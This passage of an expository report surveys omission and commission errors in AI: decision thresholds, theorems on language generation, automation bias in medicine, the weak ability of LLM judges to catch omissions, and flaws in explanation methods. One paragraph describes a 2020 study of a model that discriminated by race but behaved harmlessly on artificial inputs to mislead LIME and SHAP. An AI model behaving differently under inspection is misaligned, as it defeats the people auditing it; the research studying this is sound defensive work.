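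Developers can also weight the two kinds of error through the training data. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of healthy examples by t / (1 − t) makes a threshold of 50% act like a threshold of t. For a threshold of 5%, developers would keep one healthy patient in 19. A hospital that buys the finished model sees a threshold of 50%, which seems to treat both errors equally, although the developers have already counted a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

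In logistic regression, discarding healthy patients mainly raises the constant b in the score's formula, so an expert who knows how common the illness is could notice the change. In a large network, the effect is spread over many parameters, and nobody could find it by reading them. The hospital could still detect it by checking the model's probabilities against its own patients' outcomes. With language models, the weighing of the two errors may lie in thousands of separate ratings of answers, and perhaps no one ever chose a ratio.

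Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, an opaque model needs stronger outside evidence for the pattern it relies on and a better account of how it works. She compares two networks that are about equally opaque, one that detects melanoma and one that researchers trained to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is a sign of melanoma, but a link between facial structure and sexual orientation is disputed, and wrongly accepting it could encourage discrimination. Closer inspection showed that the second network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle. Sullivan is writing about when a model helps scientists understand something, and she doesn't address when an organisation may use one. A hospital might reasonably accept a model that predicts well without explaining anything, but it would still need to decide how much evidence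 of good prediction is enough.

### A game between an adversary and a generator

Developers of language models face a similar choice between saying less and risking more falsehoods, although no single threshold controls a model's answer. The NOHARM benchmark found that completeness and restraint conflict in medical advice. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a game that lets mathematicians study this conflict without assuming anything about how the model works. In the game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind.

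1. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K.
2. At each step the adversary shows the generator a string from K. The order is up to the adversary, but every string in K must appear eventually.
3. The generator replies with a string that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells it whether the reply belongs to K.

The generator succeeds if every reply after some step belongs to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one generator succeeds for every countable collection of languages (one that can be written as a list). The result was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting collections, no learner can reliably work out which language K is.

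A simple collection shows why generating is easier than identifying. It contains the set of all integers and, for every integer m, the set of integers from m upwards. If the adversary shows 3, 7 and 5, the generator can reply with 8, which belongs to every candidate that contains those three numbers. The generator never makes a mistake if it always gives a number larger than any it has seen. But if K is the set of all integers, it may never produce any of the infinitely many negative numbers, all of which are valid.

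### When full coverage is impossible

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that no generator can solve this problem for the integers. They required that, from some step on, the generator could stop looking at examples and list the rest of K by itself. It may include a finite number of invalid strings in the list, and strings that either player has already produced count as covered. The adversary defeats any such generator as follows:

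1. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if K were the integers from 0 upwards. At some step the generator's list must contain only finitely many negative numbers, or it would fail if K really were that set.
2. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if K started at −1. At some later step the list must contain only finitely many numbers below −1.
3. The adversary shows −2 and carries on in the same way for ever.

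The adversary ends up showing every integer, so K is the set of all integers. But at infinitely many steps the generator's list leaves out almost all the negative numbers, so there is no step after which it always covers K. A generator that avoided this by listing all the integers would have failed in one of the earlier stages if the adversary had stopped there.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) had already found a wider conflict. It assumed the examples are random samples from K, which is closer to how developers train real models. If no learner can identify the languages in a collection, no generator in a broad class can both avoid invalid outputs and cover all of K. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do.

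*On Characterizations for Language Generation*, a second paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), removed the restriction to that class. A generator can produce exactly the unseen strings of K if and only if a learner could identify K. This roughly requires each language to have a finite set of examples that rules out every smaller candidate. The set of all integers has no such examples, because any finite set of integers also fits a smaller candidate, the integers from its lowest member upwards. The task is easier if the generator may miss a finite number of strings, but it is still impossible for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

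Small changes to the rules can greatly affect what a generator can achieve. Charikar and Pabbaraju consider a collection made up of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. No learner can identify these languages, but a generator that outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers any of them with at most one mistake. Examples of invalid strings help even more. A generator that sees strings labelled as outside K as well as strings from K can achieve full coverage without invalid outputs for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for training language models on human feedback, which gives them examples of what not to say.

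### Settling for part of the language

The conflict is also milder if the generator only has to cover a share of K. To measure this share, we list the strings of K in a fixed order and track, as n grows, what fraction of the first n the generator ever produces. The original algorithm's share could shrink to zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a positive share is always possible. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee from one eighth to one half for every countable collection, still with only finitely many mistakes.

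The best possible guarantee is to cover half of K, because the generator may not repeat strings the adversary has shown, and the adversary can show about half of K first. This is true even if the generator knows K, so the limit does not come from the risk of generating invalid strings. The guarantee falls when examples are missing, so if the adversary only ever shows a tenth of K, the generator can be sure of covering only a twentieth.

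A generator can cover a good share of a language overall and still never mention some topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate language at once. If they lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, this can be impossible. Better coverage of one candidate then means worse coverage of another. As with the threshold, the designer has to decide which to favour, because mathematics doesn't determine the choice.

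*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets the generator make infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share of the output tends to zero. This raises the guaranteed recall from 5% to 90% when the adversary shows a steady tenth of K. The gain is possible because a generator can work through every possible string at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and choose safe outputs at all other steps. Its mistakes become ever rarer, yet it eventually produces everything in K that the adversary does not show. But it reaches the hundredth string only at step 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, so such a guarantee may be useless in practice.

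Allowing more mistakes does not always increase coverage, either. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied collections too large to write as a list. For any share up to one half, they constructed a collection in which no generator can guarantee covering more than that share of K, no matter how often it is allowed to be wrong.

### From the game to real models

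The impossibility results hold even with unlimited computation, so faster computers would not overturn them. But the game differs from real use. Its generator learns only from valid strings, while real models train on text that contains errors and developers also penalise bad answers. Full coverage in the game means being able to produce every valid string. A model that cannot produce every true medical statement could still correctly answer a patient's question about a headache, which requires only a few particular facts.

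The positive results are just as limited, because a generator that eventually stops making mistakes may make any number of them first. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) points out that success in the limit may give no control over errors in a finite run, which is the only kind a real model has. The generator also may not be able to detect when it has made its last mistake. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) treats certifying success as a stricter requirement than succeeding.

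So the theorems do not show that a hospital's language model must invent more facts if it omits fewer. Kleinberg and Wei themselves cite evidence that training can reduce hallucination and widen a model's range of outputs at the same time.

### Better models

Both kinds of error can fall when a model gets better information or makes better use of what it has. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, a hospital that flagged half of them at random would expect 2.5 misses and 47.5 false alarms. If a new blood test were positive for four of the five ill patients and ten of the 95 healthy ones, flagging those who tested positive would give one miss and ten false alarms. The hospital would still have to choose a threshold, but it would have better options.

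In the test of short factual questions by Kalai and colleagues, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones when it declined to answer if two attempts disagreed, so this remedy traded one kind of error for the other. Gemini 3 Pro, however, gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5, both with and without the remedy, so it was the better model on these questions.

Changes can also increase both kinds of error, as happened when Asgari and colleagues had a language model list the facts of a consultation before writing the clinical note. A developer who sees more false alarms after an update therefore cannot assume that the model now misses less. To find out, the developer has to count both kinds of error in the old and new versions on the same cases.

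## Do the people and systems that check outputs catch the errors?

People and automated checkers catch some of a model's errors but miss many, and people who see a wrong suggestion often adopt it. Language models that check other models' work detect false statements much better than omissions. Listing the facts an output should contain and then looking for each one helps, but still finds fewer than half of the omissions.

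### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and linked it to two kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when a person misses an event because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission occurs when a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking other information.

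Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured errors of omission and commission in a simple flight simulation. Eighty students each completed eight short flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Across the flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to report six events and gave wrong advice about another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

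Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed its wrong advice at least once. But on average they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so too much faith in its reliability cannot explain their errors.

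Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, although the abstract of the 1999 paper states the opposite and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. The aid prevented about 11 mistakes on the events it handled correctly and added about six on the 12 events where it failed. An aid with this record would still do more harm than good if it tended to fail in emergencies.

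### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Experienced professionals can also fail to catch errors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

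*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings of the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers, and each percentage is based on 30 readings.

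*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for doctors, treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for further research, not as proof. These experiments also include many more wrong suggestions than a good system would give, so they can't show whether doctors do better or worse with AI overall. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopies cited in the review, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it.

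But relying on AI may weaken a doctor's own ability to check it. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Advice from language models

A person who asks a language model for advice has to describe the problem well and then judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested whether people could do this. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide how urgently to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever that person would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

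| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people using language models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% of the time when they received the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. People then omitted many of the models' correct suggestions from their final answers. The doctors in the NOHARM study did the same with GPT-5.4's suggestions. People were also not good at rejecting wrong suggestions. On average,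 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those people listed afterwards.

The study by Bean and colleagues is strong evidence about the models it tested, because it was large, randomised and preregistered. But the participants were not ill, and newer models may ask better questions. When the researchers repeated the test with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people and made different mistakes, so simulations are a poor substitute for testing with users.

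Access to a language model does not always improve doctors' diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Training people to use AI may not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Doctors given a version with deliberate errors in its advice scored significantly lower than those given an error-free version. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

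A control group without AI matters because doctors may reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. Using an AI assistant raised how often the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% of consultations to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who had not seen it. The suggestion may therefore account for only 17 of those 55.8 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

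*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when an assessment was wrong.

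### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which a checker can compare with the source. To find an omission, the checker has to work out what the output should have contained, decide which of those things matter, and search the whole output for each. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy once in a long consultation and the note leaves it out, someone who sees only the note has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

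Deciding which details matter is itself difficult. Fox and colleagues had two language models rate the importance of the same details from consultations. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric and a different pair of models, it rose to 0.66.

Language models may have a further difficulty with omissions, because their attention layers can't attend to missing text. Fu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, gave models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the type of text, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average for deletions.

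People may not have the same imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

Human review can remove many mistakes. It reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking. But doctors probably vary in how carefully they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer.

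### Language models as judges

Human review takes time, so developers often use a second language model, known as a judge, to check the first. *IatroBench* compared two ways of judging the answers to its clinical scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used a standard rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a protocol written by a physician that listed four to eight critical actions for each scenario and required a separate grade for each.

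The protocol found omission harm in 372 of 540 answers, and the standard judge scored 303 of those 372 (81.5%) as zero. An earlier version of the paper, based on a larger set of answers, reached the same conclusion. The standard judge tended to accept an answer that engaged with the patient's problem, while the protocol tested whether the answer left the patient with a workable plan. An answer that only advises seeing a doctor can therefore satisfy the standard judge but fail the protocol.

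The 81.5% is not a general rate at which judges miss omissions, because the benchmark's scenarios provoke excessive caution and its main scorer is a language model. Physicians agreed only moderately with each other in a check on 100 answers (weighted kappa of 0.571), although 96% of their scores were within one point of each other. When used as judges, Google's models gave lower scores for omission harm than Anthropic's did, even with identical rubrics, so the standard rubric was not the only reason for the gap.

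An automated check can also create omissions. *IatroBench* found that a filter removed 33.2% of GPT-5.2's answers to doctors and none of its answers to patients. In a scenario about a patient rationing insulin, it removed nine of ten answers to doctors, and the one that remained was clinically excellent. The filter seems to have reacted to the number of drug names and doses in an answer, regardless of whether it was dangerous.

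To test whether judges catch omissions, Fox and colleagues checked clinical notes against the transcripts, repaired them, and then made copies with one error each, so they knew where each error was. Their main test had 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with a fact added or changed. They tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

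When the judges compared a correct note with an altered copy, they ranked the copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs if it contained false content, but in only 50% to 63% if it lacked a fact. (Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%.) In practice, a judge has no correct note for comparison. When notes were judged one at a time, the best version of the judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged about 41% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete ones.

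Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and using software to search for a better prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, as moving a threshold does. All eight versions used the same GPT model, which did not reason before answering. A Gemini judge did better in one version, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete notes, but it too was much better at detecting false content than omissions. The lead author works for Composo, which uses such judges commercially.

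Detecting false content is also hard when the judge has no transcript and must rely on its medical knowledge. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw one note at a time and passed a pair only if they flagged the wrong note and cleared the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would pass 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, and the best passed 28.0%. GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model tested on only one of the four test sets, passed 42.3%.

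A common measure of performance can hide this failure. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. It passes no pairs, yet its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which looks respectable. The small model Gemma 3-4B came close to flagging every note. It flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors, cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and passed 4.6% of pairs.

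The models often located the relevant sentence but failed to classify it correctly as right or wrong. On one test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it had cited that sentence in both of them 38% of the time on average. These results cover mostly small and medium-sized models, and leading models may do much better. The test sets contained only substituted facts, so the study does not measure how well models find omissions.

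### Listing the facts before checking

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with smaller ones. The judge lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then checks whether the note contains each one, asking, for example, "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

They tested this as a pipeline of separate steps and as a single prompt, which their search software had arrived at independently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the rates in their main test, the results would be:

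| Method | Omissions found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives scores | 8 | about 59 | 12% |
| List and check, separate steps | 25 | about 24 | 50% |
| List and check, single prompt | 37 | about 56 | 40% |

The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can quickly confirm or dismiss the warning. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts, a physician who did not know which verdict came from which system agreed with the pipeline in all ten. But the thresholds did not work for notes from commercial scribes, and the researchers had to recalibrate the single prompt for those notes.

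Both methods still miss most omissions. They do especially badly when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere, such as a finding that appears in the conclusion but not in the examination section. A list drawn from the transcript also can't reveal a question that the doctor should have asked but didn't.

### Second readings and prior judgement

A second checker helps most when it misses different errors than the first does. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same errors, both will still miss 30%.

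In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed, were slightly less common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, although it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

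Another way to keep a person's judgement independent is to have them commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order affects accuracy. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%.

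The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better. Answering first did not improve accuracy, but the AI was right more often than the doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. Researchers would need to test cases where the model is wrong to find out whether answering first helps doctors catch its errors.

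The AI's analysis was also not fully independent when the doctors answered first, because their answers were included in its input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion therefore has to keep the doctor and the model from seeing each other's answers.

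## Do explanations of a model reveal its errors?

Explanations reveal some of a model's errors, but they contain errors of their own. An explanation can credit a feature that the model does not use, which is an error of commission, or leave out a feature that affected the result, which is an error of omission. In some experiments, explanations exposed a faulty model when the fault was easy to see. In several other experiments, they made little difference or led people to accept wrong answers more often.

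### The main methods

Post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain a finished model's output without changing the model. Unlike mechanistic interpretability, most of these methods work mainly from how the output changes with the input.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model with a linear one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. For an email in the junk folder, it works like this:

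1. LIME makes many altered copies of the email by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the filter on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model g, with only a few features, to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Here z is a copy, f(z) is the filter's score for it and π(z) is its weight.
5. It reports the weights of g, for instance that "prize" raised the score and "meeting" lowered it.

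Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. In effect, we reveal the features one at a time, note how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. An exact calculation usually takes too long, so the popular tool SHAP estimates the scores.

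A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline, often a black image. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along a straight path between the two.

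A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have succeeded with $200 more income. One common method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the real input x, and λ sets how much it matters to reach y′.

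### How an explanation errs

Suppose two features are perfect copies of one fair coin, so both are 1 or both are 0. The model's output is simply the first feature, x₁, and the second, x₂, has no effect. In a case where both are 1, the output is 1. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too |
| Both | 1 |

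Whichever of x₁ and x₂ we reveal first adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets an average of 0.25, so the explanation gives half the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

The mistake comes from using conditional expectations, which let x₂ act as a proxy for x₁. The alternative is to set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ independently. The expected output is then 0.5, so the explanation attributes the full 0.5 to x₁ and zero to x₂. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* calls the two approaches observational and interventional and notes that both have trade-offs.

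An explanation can also omit the only feature that matters. Suppose an analyst measures contributions against a single baseline case in which both coins show 1. The output is 1 whichever features we take from the baseline, so both coins get a score of zero. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness with a black baseline. A black pixel matches the baseline, so it scores zero even if the diagnosis depended on a dark patch.

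The choice between observational and interventional Shapley values matters for the made-up diagnostic model that relied only on whether a doctor had ordered a blood test. At the hospital that supplied the data, the symptom and the test always occurred together, so observational values are the same for that model as for the safe version that relies on the symptom. Interventional values reveal the danger by attributing the model's predictions entirely to the test, because computing them involves running the model on patients who never appear in the data, such as one with the test but no symptom.

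Explanation methods that test a model on artificial inputs can miss its faults. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial inputs, so their explanations attributed the model's decisions to the harmless rule.

### Sanity checks and disagreement

Nobody knows the true explanation for most real models, so researchers test explanation methods on models they have deliberately damaged or manipulated. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A saliency map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the upper layers were randomized.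 These maps mostly traced edges in the image, which can look convincing because edges outline the object. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

A hospital would want to know whether explanations can reveal that a network relies on a signal nobody knew to look for. A later study, also led by Adebayo (2022), tested this by training networks to rely on signals planted in the images. The explanation methods did poorly at revealing these signals, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background, which a map cannot easily show. Some methods also made errors of commission, indicating that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not.

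Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation methods often differed on which features mattered most for the same output, and that data scientists lacked a principled way to choose between them. Even a single method can give different explanations of the same output. SHAP's estimates depend on random sampling, and Martens and colleagues describe a credit decision for which two runs give different sets of important features.

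Disagreement among the methods does not prove that any of them has failed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to the methods' different assumptions, such as the baseline or how they alter the input, and argue that researchers should report these choices. That would help a specialist, but a loan applicant who receives a list of reasons would still have no way to judge whether the baseline was sensible.

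### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail at questions people commonly use them to answer. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

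For example, a lender's model might use only income. It gives an applicant a score of 0.7, and the average score is 0.5. A complete explanation method has to attribute the difference of +0.2 to income, because income is the only feature. But if the applicant earned slightly more, the model's score might rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.6. The explanation is +0.2 either way, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a raise would help.

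The scores still don't settle such questions when a model has more features. Suppose someone uses them to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time for rising models and 50% for falling ones, a total of 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total. The result holds for any sufficiently rich class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size. A score of zero also doesn't show that the output is insensitive to a feature.

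The theorem concerns the worst possible model, not the particular one a lender has. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend testing the effect of income directly, by changing it, running the model again and repeating this as often as necessary. Anyone with access to the model can do this, without a theory of what makes an input important.

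*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, since a short list of scores can't describe a very complicated function. It then proves that scores for single features also fail on very simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the two coins, the pair would get 0.5, which is correct but doesn't show which coin the model uses.

A more practical defence is that the scores work under conditions that people can state. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values become informative if the model is stable, meaning that similar people get similar outputs. Some interpretations also require the model to add up separate effects without interactions. In one example, people of nearly the same age had age scores with opposite signs. But developers seldom guarantee stability,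 and interactions are a large part of what makes a model inscrutable.

Correlated features cause a further problem when developers retrain a model. The weight may shift by chance from the symptom to the blood test, so a ranking that correctly describes each version has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every feature in order) when features are correlated in this way. Leaving the symptom and the test unranked would avoid the conflict, but it would not show which of them the model relies on more, and the hospital needs to know that most.

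### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero while giving an irrelevant one a nonzero score.

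Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. The model's outputs are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1 because x₁ is 1, and changing x₂ would make no difference. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 if we know only x₁, 1.25 if we know only x₂, and 1 if we know both. Revealing x₁ first adds 0.25, but revealing it second subtracts 0.25, so its score is zero. Revealing x₂ first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. The explanation therefore omits x₁, which fixed the output, and credits x₂, which had no influence on it.

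In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common such failures are by checking every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features except the two whose output never changes, 65,534 functions in total. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score.

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because each function has 16 possible inputs and is counted if the explanation fails on any one of them. Counted by input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at most 10% of the time, and ranked first in only 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases (0.16%). Real models are also not a random draw from all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the reversal can occur with any number of yes-or-no features,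 but the proof does not show how often it occurs in a hospital's model.

In the table above, x₂ affects the model's output when x₁ is 0, and Shapley values average over such cases. This averaging is mathematically defensible, but someone who asks why the model rejected a particular applicant usually wants to know what decided that case. As an answer to that question, a score of zero for the deciding feature is wrong.

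The critics' later paper, *The Explanation Game* (2025), attributes the problem to the function v, not to Shapley's formula. One possible fix along these lines would replace v with a function that gives a set of features 1 point if fixing them guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ would then score 1 and x₂ would score 0. Checking such a guarantee for a large network is much harder than averaging a sample of its outputs.

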